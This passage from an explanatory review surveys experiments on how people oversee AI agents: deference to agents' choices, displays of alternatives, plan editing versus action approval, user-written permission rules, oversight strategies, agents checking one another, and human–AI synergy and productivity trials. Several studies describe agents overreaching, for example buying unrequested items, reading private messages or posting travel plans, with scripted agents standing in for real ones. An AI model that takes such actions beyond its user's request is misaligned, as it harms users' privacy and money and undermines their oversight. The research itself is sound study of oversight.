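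It is unclear how far the trial's results apply to ordinary work. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Analysts who know their subject well may have firmer views about choices such as how to measure a farm's productivity. The researchers also told the agent to argue for one side. Without that instruction, an agent might present its preference less forcefully or mention the alternative.

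### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

If people defer to an agent partly because they never see the alternatives, one remedy is to show them those alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state and finds the correct price for state residents. The teacher checks the trace, sees nothing wrong, and has to pay a surcharge at the door. An agent path map shows the choices the agent could have made differently and where each alternative would have led. People look at the map after the run, so the agent doesn't have to interrupt them with questions.

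The researchers tested the idea on 48 people with questions about data. Participants first said what they believed the answer was, then saw one or more AI-generated analyses, and then gave their belief again. All the analyses were defensible, but they could produce very different results. In the baseline condition, participants saw a single analysis with an extreme result. In the others, they saw three analyses or nine. The measure was weight of advice, which in its usual form is

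weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (AI's result − first belief)

Suppose someone first thinks that a service raises yields by 2%, sees an analysis that puts the increase at 10%, and revises their estimate to 6%. They moved 4 of the 8 percentage points toward the analysis, so the weight is 4/8, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the analysis, and 1 means they fully adopted its estimate.

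Participants gave less weight to the extreme result when they saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of all the defensible results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this a reduction in overreliance, but it was closer to a reduction in deference, because the extreme analysis wasn't wrong. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely thought of a specific alternative on their own.

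Part of the improvement follows from the design. The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so anyone who averaged a wider set of results would have moved towards the median without thinking harder about the assumptions. That shift is still useful, because it stops one arbitrary analysis from determining the conclusion. But it doesn't show that people became better at choosing the analysis that suited their own circumstances, which is what the teacher needed.

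With the display, participants also reported that the material was harder and its presentation took more effort to deal with, and they reported a small increase in the effort that helps people understand. Showing nine analyses had little advantage over showing three, and participants reported slightly more of this useful effort with three. A small sample of alternatives may therefore be enough, and it would also take less computing time.

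*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a research system that shows an agent's choices while the agent is still working. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and often waited between 15 seconds and several minutes for a result. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, but this felt like wasted time and most found its trace hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended.

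Sidecar puts a second chat beside the main one. It shows decisions the agent made without instructions and ideas the user might want to explore. For example, someone building a web page for a potluck might ask the agent to add a way of assigning dishes, then consider other ways while it works. The side chat can't change the agent's work, so users can safely try out half-formed ideas. They can also ignore the suggestions.

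Sixteen people built a web application or made a video with Sidecar and without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time switching away during waits, felt more involved in the agent's work, and considered alternatives they said they wouldn't have thought of. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. However, they found the work more mentally demanding, because they now spent the waits interpreting each suggestion and working out how it related to the main conversation. This was hardest when a suggestion was about something several steps ahead.

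Neither study measured a flip rate, so neither shows that its display would have changed the decisions in Anthropic's trial. A person could notice that an agent chose yield per hectare and still accept that choice. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, and the effect of these ideas on flip rates also needs testing. Researchers could assign the agent's preference by coin flip, randomly give half the participants the new display, and compare the flip rates of the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flip rate from 72 points to 50, they would need about 200 decisions in each half. At four decisions per person, that means about 100 participants in total, twice as many as in the original trial, and more if people who defer once tend to defer again.

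## Comparing ways of organising agents and people

A booking agent may do well when its user approves every payment but badly when the user rewrites its plan. Researchers compare such arrangements by randomly assigning people to them and measuring the results. They can use any of the methods described earlier, from trust questionnaires to planted errors.

### What a comparison can change

For the Lisbon trip, an experiment could change any of these:

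| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | The agent plans alone | The traveller edits the plan before work starts |
| Who approves | The traveller approves every payment | An AI check approves most payments and refers doubtful ones to the traveller |
| When the user may step in | Only before work starts | At any time |
| Number of agents | One agent does everything | Separate agents handle flights, hotels and the budget |
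| Whether the coordinator is visible | The traveller sees one assistant and one report | The traveller sees which agent did what, and their messages to each other |

A fair comparison keeps the model, the tools and the budget the same. If a version with three agents also runs on a newer model, any improvement in the trips may be due to the model. If only that version can open the hotels' own websites, the extra information may explain the improvement. The budget, meaning the computing or money the system is allowed to use, is easy to overlook. Three agents that send each other messages might generate three times as much text as a single agent. With the same budget, the single agent could have compared more flights or checked its own work.

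Researchers should also count the user's time, but they can't hold it constant, because orchestrations differ partly in how much work each requires from the user. A traveller who approves 30 separate actions does more work than one who approves a single plan. The study therefore has to report how many minutes users spent alongside the results.

Researchers can also change two things in one experiment by using four groups. If some people edit the agent's plan and some approve its actions, the calculations are:

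effect of editing = average of the two groups that edit − average of the two groups that don't

interaction = (both − editing only) − (approving only − neither)

The interaction shows whether approving actions helps more when the person has also edited the plan. Two separate experiments would miss it.

### Editing plans and approving actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used this design with 248 people recruited online and an agent that ran everyday errands in a simulation. In one group, the agent planned and acted alone. People in another group reviewed each action before the agent took it, and could accept it, comment on it or replace it. A third group edited the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, and the last group did both. Nobody could change the plan once the agent had started work.

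Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. In a pilot study, nine people had rated the currency exchange, the credit card payment and the TV repair as riskier than the other three. Those were also the tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Approving only | Editing only | Both |
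|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a return flight | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a tour of Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

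By the formulas above, editing lowered the average by 2 points, approving raised it by 4, and the interaction was 10. He and colleagues found no reliable difference between the averages, so these figures are little evidence of effects beyond their sample.

Three of the individual tasks did show reliable differences. Editing the agent's plan corrected a few of the currency exchanges but introduced errors into some of the alarms, for which the original plan had been perfect. Approving the agent's actions helped with the tour of Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even with approval, more than three-quarters of the tours came out wrong.

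People given editing tools tended to use them whether or not the plan needed it. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and the average quality of the three sound plans fell from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, which was highest in the group that did nothing. Scores on a final trust questionnaire didn't differ detectably between the groups.

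The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations behind current ones, and failed on about a third of the tasks even with a perfect plan, so the success rates are out of date. People's tendency to tinker with sound plans is more likely to have lasted, and it would do more harm with a better agent, because more of the plans would be sound. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three research systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person involved than alone. Those results are consistent with the mixed ones here if people help mainly where the agent is weak.

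Involving people looks better in one of the paper's analyses, which excludes every task in which a person's edits had made the plan worse. The average for the group that did both then rises to 58%. But this exclusion removes failures only from the groups that could edit, so the unfiltered figures in the table are a fairer comparison.

### Why people trusted flawed plans

He and colleagues also tested whether people's trust was calibrated. After the planning stage, they asked each person whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. A "yes" to a perfect plan or a "no" to an imperfect one counted as calibrated. On average, about 50% of answers were calibrated in every group, with or without editing.

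That number reflects a tendency to trust plans whether they were sound or flawed, rather than guessing. Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit saw the same three sound plans and three flawed ones, so a person who trusted all six would score exactly 50%. In the results for the separate tasks, people in these groups trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones. In signal detection terms, d′ was zero, with a strong bias towards trust.

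The currency task shows how a plan can look right and still fail. The user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan covered both transactions in numbered steps, so comparing it with the request would not have revealed a problem. But it put both transactions under one main step, and the software carried out only one action per main step, so one transaction never took place. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants, but the plan did not mention it. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

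Having people approve the actions didn't solve the problem either. They could reject or correct an action the agent proposed, but they couldn't add a step for an action it had left out, and the success rate stayed at 0%. Letting people veto actions protects them against unwanted actions but not missing ones. He et al. suggest showing the action that each step would produce while the user can still edit the plan, which would have shown that the transaction was missing. They also suggest a trial run in simulation, after which the user decides whether to change anything.

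Their measure of calibration also has a weakness, because it compared people's answers about the outcome with the quality of the plan. It counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent got the right result 78% of the time when left alone. Trust in the plan for Japan counted as calibrated, even though that plan led to the right result 6% of the time. A second measure, based on a question asked after the agent had finished, compared people's trust with the actual result. On this measure, calibration was between 64% and 66% in all four groups, so involvement still made no difference. Calibration was slightly worse among people who had more experience with automatic assistants or were more inclined to trust machines in general.

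### Permission rules written in advance

Approving a plan covers one job, whereas a permission rule can cover a whole class of actions, such as spending money, before the user knows what the agent will try to buy. In principle, this spares people the repeated prompts that wear down their attention.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Examples included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

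One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the user. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

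| | Approve everything | AI review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with AI review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too small to be reliable over a single day. It might grow with use, since people write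 the rules only once.

The rules people wrote explain part of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the user when the action comes up. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and 199 came back to users as prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

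It is less clear why they approved so many prompts. People in this group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so the 66.8% leaves out actions that their "never" rules had already blocked. That can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all 245 actions still went ahead, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Fatigue is also an unlikely reason, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts. Perhaps having written rules made the agent seem safely under control, but the study didn't ask people for their reasons. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for things they had said before the task that the agent should never do.

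People had some reason to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride they needed, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. But for private information, every action in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing people needed. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" there, since they couldn't know what would come up that day. Yan suggests basing rules on people's past decisions. For example, if someone repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could propose an "allow" rule for that person only.

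In the group with AI review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. Users then approved nearly half of the overreach, so flagging it protects them only if they refuse it.

All the groups reported a high degree of control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. *Looks Fine to Me* found the same gap between perceived and effective oversight among programmers. If a company chose a permission system based only on how much in control users felt, it would have no reason to reject the one that blocked the least.

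Not every approval was a mistake, however. Someone who says yes to $12 of travel insurance may want it, and participants had little reason to refuse because no real money was involved. That affects all three groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. A bigger concern is that Yan recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone when it turned out too small, so the later participants weren't randomly assigned. The late additions didn't create the gap with the group that approved everything, which was 25 points in the original random sample, though that sample had only 16 rule-writers. The groups also differed in several ways at once, including when people made decisions and how broad those decisions were, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the gap.

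### Preventing bad actions and correcting them

A way of organising agents and people can protect people by making bad actions rarer or by helping people correct the ones that occur. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on the live web, using agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. They define each strategy by how it divides work between person and agent and how closely it involves the person. This lets them compare whole strategies, whereas earlier research had mostly tested single interface features.

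The strategy affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions more reliably than whether they could correct the ones they saw. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who compared agents' reports with their logs, cite the study for this result. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in people's success at intervening.

A little arithmetic shows why the two should be reported separately:

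harm rate = share of tasks with a problematic action × (1 − share of those actions that the user corrects)

Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 20% of tasks and users correct 30% of those actions. The harm rate is then 20% × 70%, or 14%. A better plan that halves the problematic actions lowers it to 7%. To get the same result through correction alone, users would have to correct 65% of the actions, more than double their previous rate. An evaluator who measured only the harm rate couldn't tell whether it fell because users corrected a larger share of problematic actions or because the agent took fewer of them.

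Correction rates are also hard to compare between strategies. They are based only on tasks in which something goes wrong, which leaves fewer cases to analyse. If agreeing on a plan prevents the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, so the correction rate could fall even though people are watching just as carefully.

Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended on both the controls people had and whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for a decision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives an example of people missing such moments even though they could see all of the agent's work and stop it. Participants oversaw agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked extras. Many agents show their written plan on one side of the screen and their live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two,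 and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast while they were looking at the plan.

The favourable result for plans does not necessarily contradict the harmful edits in *Plan-Then-Execute*, because the two studies measured different things. A plan can keep an agent from doing anything objectionable while a careless edit still leaves the user with the wrong alarm. The agents also differed, and people did different things with the plans. The studies agree more closely on live supervision, where being able to intervene did not ensure that people intervened well.

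People rated no strategy best on every measure, and their trust differed most clearly between contexts. A strategy that does best in an experiment with a single task could therefore do worse than others on another task. In practice, developers use a mix of strategies, including the four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues identified.

### One agent or several

The experiments by He, Yan and Chen and their colleagues varied the person's role in the work, but none compared one agent with several. *Beyond Scene Description* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make that comparison. The paper is about making virtual worlds accessible to blind and low-vision users. In a virtual lecture hall, a user may need to hear about a new slide, a classmate speaking and a chair in the way at once, but an assistant that described everything would drown out the lecturer.

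Their proposed system, MetaBlind, has eight specialised agents, for example for navigation, social interaction and safety. None of them speaks to the user. Each passes its information to an orchestrator, which gives every item a priority:

priority = w₁ × safety + w₂ × relevance to the goal + w₃ × urgency + w₄ × confidence + w₅ × fit with the user's preferences − w₆ × listening load

The weights w₁ to w₆ set how much each consideration counts. The orchestrator then chooses the set of items with the highest total priority that fits within a limit on listening load, and it must include any safety warnings. Suppose the limit is 5 units. A warning about a chair must be included and has a load of 1. The answer to the student's question about a diagram has a priority of 6 and a load of 4, and news of a classmate's raised hand has a priority of 2 and a load of 2. The student hears the warning and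 the answer, and the orchestrator holds the news about the classmate until the next gap. If no item is worth its listening load, the orchestrator stays silent.

In the planned experiment, blind and low-vision people would use MetaBlind or a single assistant in a virtual classroom, conference, shop and workplace. Both systems would have the same underlying models, access to the virtual world and ways of communicating with the user. Scripted events would ensure that everyone met the same obstacle or interruption at about the same point. Each task would have a result that researchers could check, such as reaching a named place or responding to someone who calls the user by name. The researchers would also count messages users considered unnecessary, time the delay between an event and its announcement, and ask users about workload, independence and trust.

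The single assistant would lack the listening limit, the safety check and the shared record that MetaBlind's agents use. If MetaBlind did better, any of these could be the reason, or it could be the division into agents. Syed and colleagues therefore include a third version, which keeps the agents but removes the limit:

| | No listening limit | Listening limit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Single assistant | Not planned |
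| Eight agents | MetaBlind without the limit | MetaBlind |

The empty cell matters because one agent with a listening limit might do as well as eight and would be simpler to build. The protocol also gives each version the same models but not the same amount of computing. MetaBlind calls on all eight of its agents in every cycle, so it could win just by using more computing. Adding the missing version and giving all four the same amount of computing would make the protocol a good template for other multi-agent systems.

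Syed and colleagues name in advance three results that would count against their design. The orchestrator might delay warnings for too long. It might hold back information people needed, causing failures to cluster in the tasks that depended on it. Or people might report the same workload in all versions, which would suggest that any benefit came from having specialised agents and not from the orchestrator's selection. Syed and colleagues consider this last result the most likely. They had not run the experiment when they published the protocol, so there is no evidence yet that MetaBlind helps people.

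### How much of the system to show

MetaBlind's user would hear only one system, not the eight agents behind it. Other designs show the agents' exchanges on screen. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a large technology company what a multi-agent system should reveal. All had built a multi-agent tool or prototype for their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other jobs such as product management.

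The interviewees' answers depended on who needed the information. Developers wanted to trace faults to their source, using logs of what information an agent fetched, why it chose a tool and what messages the agents exchanged. One developer wanted to know what information each agent had at every moment, because a decision could go wrong there. Ordinary users, in the interviewees' view, needed a plain account of what the system can and can't do, and evidence that it works. People responsible for legal compliance needed to trace how the system had used data.

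The builders also disagreed about how to show agents working together. One thought that agents that talk in a group should be shown as a group chat, and agents that pass work from one to the next should be shown as a flow diagram. Another objected that agents talking to each other doesn't justify giving the user a chat window. Naik and colleagues point out that different people's needs can conflict, since the detail a developer wants may confuse a user, and a summary for users may leave out what an auditor needs.

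The "catch-22" in the title concerns timing. According to one interviewee, organisations need transparency to trust a system in the long run, but people deciding whether to adopt one first want to know that it works, and they ask for transparency only after they depend on it. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If so, users who care little about seeing the agents in a study of first impressions may care a lot when studied again after a costly mistake.

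These are the opinions of 13 people at one company, and nobody tested the displays they described. An experiment could test them by showing travellers the same run and changing only the display. Some travellers would see a single report on the Lisbon trip, some a list of what each agent did, and others the agents' full conversation. If the researchers planted a wrong date in the hotel agent's work, they could record how many travellers in each group noticed it and how many could tell which agent had made the error. Identifying the agent would matter more to a developer than to a traveller, who mainly needs the right hotel dates.

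### When agents check one another

In a multi-agent system, the agents may also check each other's work. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) used a game to measure how much they do so. Four agents are locked in a room, and each solves one of four arithmetic puzzles. To escape, one of them has to volunteer a password made up of all four answers, but the others keep their answers hidden. An agent can pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. The right password frees everyone, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents who escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

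Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script, so Chen controlled when it was wrong. An agent that skips a check saves a coin but risks relying on a bad answer, and Chen treats this restraint as trust. Some models check more than others from the start. To allow for that, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games:

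reduction in checking = 1 − (checks per game with memory / checks per game without memory)

The table shows the results when the scripted teammate was always right.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |
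| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% |

The four more capable models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%, and the two smaller ones by much less. The paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically reliable. The counts include checks on all teammates, most of which were copies of the same model. Without memory, only 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on the scripted teammate, so its large reduction came mostly from checking its own copies less.

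After the scripted teammate got its first answer wrong, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro also singled it out, whereas the two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team. The timing of mistakes also mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate after two wrong answers in a row, but only 24% when the two mistakes were further apart.

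Constant checking reduced survival in this game. In the games with mistakes, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible isn't a safety policy. That holds where delay is very harmful, as it is under these rules, but a game with a harsher penalty for wrong answers could favour the cautious model. The puzzles were simple, and each model had only five runs with the reliable teammate, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work.

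None of these figures measures a person's trust, because no person took part. Suppose the flight, hotel and budget agents behind a booking service stop checking one another after 50 good trips. A traveller who sees only one assistant doesn't know this and trusts the service as much as before. If the hotel agent then starts to misread dates, that same level of trust becomes too high. Trust can also be too low if the agents check each other constantly and fill the screen with queries, making a dependable service look unreliable.

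More consistent behaviour doesn't measure a person's trust either. With a new orchestration, an agent might choose the same hotel in nine reruns out of ten, up from six. That may make it more dependable, but an agent that always buys a non-refundable fare without asking is also consistent. The traveller books the trip once and never sees the reruns. To learn whether the orchestration changes trust, researchers would have to let travellers use both versions, ask how much they trust each one, and see which payments they let it make alone.

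## Measuring whether people and agents do better together

People can trust an agent, understand it and catch many of its mistakes, yet still get worse results with it than the agent would get alone. To find out whether this is happening, researchers compare three groups, or arms, on the same tasks. In one arm, people work alone. In another, the agent works alone, which usually means that someone writes its instructions and nobody checks the result. In the third, people and the agent work together. Two differences between the scores matter:

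augmentation = together − person alone

synergy = together − the better of person alone and agent alone

Augmentation measures whether the agent helps the person, and synergy measures whether the two do better together than the better of them does alone. Augmentation may be all that matters where the law requires a person to stay in charge. A company that is free to automate a job also needs to measure synergy.

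Suppose a company tries all three arms on business trips and gets these results:

| | Correct bookings | Staff time per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 35 minutes |
| Agent alone | 80% | 5 minutes |
| Together | 84% | 25 minutes |

Judged by correct bookings, augmentation is 14 percentage points and synergy is 4. But the people working with the agent spent 20 minutes per trip on checking. If a correct booking is worth €100 to the company and staff time costs €0.50 a minute, the average value of a trip is

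person alone = 0.70 × €100 − 35 × €0.50 = €52.50

agent alone = 0.80 × €100 − 5 × €0.50 = €77.50

together = 0.84 × €100 − 25 × €0.50 = €71.50

Augmentation is now €19, but synergy is −€6, because the checking costs €10 and adds only €4 worth of correct bookings. If a correct booking were worth more than €250, the checking would add more than it costs. Researchers therefore need to decide which costs and benefits to count before they run the study.

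Synergy is also harder to estimate. When the person and the agent are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a small study has probably been a little lucky. That makes the baseline too high and the estimate of synergy too low.

### Help without synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of them tested AI systems that gave advice, not agents. On average, people did better with AI than alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but the combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

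The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options and synergy was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, synergy was +0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two was reliable, but the gain in creation tasks may have been due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the entire decision and the person then made the final choice.

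It mattered even more who was better alone. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, show both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
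| Classify photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Both tasks left room for synergy. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would have judged 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds correctly. The people judging reviews often had a correct answer available but picked the wrong one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) similarly concludes, from a formal analysis and data, that synergy depends mainly on how people and AI combine their judgements, and less on how accurate each is alone.

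The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for new experiments, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to measure synergy. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some numbers may be wrong. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind current ones.

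Augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports the idea that having both make the same decision wastes effort, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Giving people a chance to learn

Someone new to an AI can't know when to overrule it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes the average result look worse than it should. They checked whether the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis gave participants a chance to learn. In the typical study, people attended one session, did 30 tasks without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback.

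In the version of the paper revised in August 2026, estimated synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. The evidence for a difference was tentative. It was stronger among studies in which the AI explained its answers:

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

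A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. Without it, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may mislead them. But the positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could still be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other feature of those experiments may explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

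Feedback on an agent's work is also less complete than feedback in a laboratory. A traveller will find out on arrival that the hotel booking has the wrong dates, but may never find out that the agent missed a better flight. More practice would therefore teach the traveller about only some of the agent's weaknesses. Measuring how much people learn takes more than one session, which is one reason *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues for following teams over several weeks.

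### Measured speed and believed speed

If people could tell how much an agent helps them, researchers could simply ask. A trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that they often can't. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI, and measured

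change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

The developers listed the tasks beforehand, so AI could not make them look more productive by splitting one job into several or writing longer code.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

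The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, so the gap is between two kinds of self-report, these records and an overall impression at the end. The records are likely to be much more accurate. Because developers could choose not to use AI, the trial tested the effect of having access to it. The trial had no arm in which AI worked alone, so it measured only augmentation. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current agents. The developers' mistaken belief is the more useful result, because better software doesn't necessarily make people better at estimating what would have happened without it.

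*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with data collection starting in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The researchers consider these figures unreliable and think they probably underestimate the time AI saves. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI, which are the tasks on which AI saves the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers less willing to take part.

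As agents improve, it will likely become harder to recruit people for the arm that works alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model, and the researchers randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, this result measures the benefit of a better model rather than of having AI at all.

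Surveys are still easy to run, and careful wording can make the answers more useful. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week may have saved that time on something that doesn't matter much. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed increases of at least tenfold, and concluded that both had overstated them. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

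### Pairing people with an agent or with each other

Another comparison replaces the agent with a second person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners shared a chat window and an editor. The agent could write text, choose images and generate new ones, but couldn't submit the finished ads. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI, but about 94% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

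The platform recorded every message and edit, so the researchers could measure how people worked as well as what they made:

| What they measured | How | Result with an agent, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ads submitted per person | 50% more |
| Communication | A language model sorted each message by purpose, such as planning or building rapport | 56% more messages, with a higher share about the task |
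| Delegation | Share of the text that the partner wrote | 58%, compared with 50% |
| Quality | Ratings from 1 to 7 by 1,168 other people | Text 0.32 points higher, images 0.14 lower |
| Diversity | How far an ad's wording was from the group's average, using numerical representations of the text | Ads more alike |

The 50% increase is per person, and a human team has two people. If two people make 10 ads together, or 5 each, a person with an agent makes 7.5. The agent therefore replaced only part of a colleague's output, though presumably at much lower cost. Ju and Aral didn't test people or the agent working alone, so the experiment can't show augmentation or synergy.

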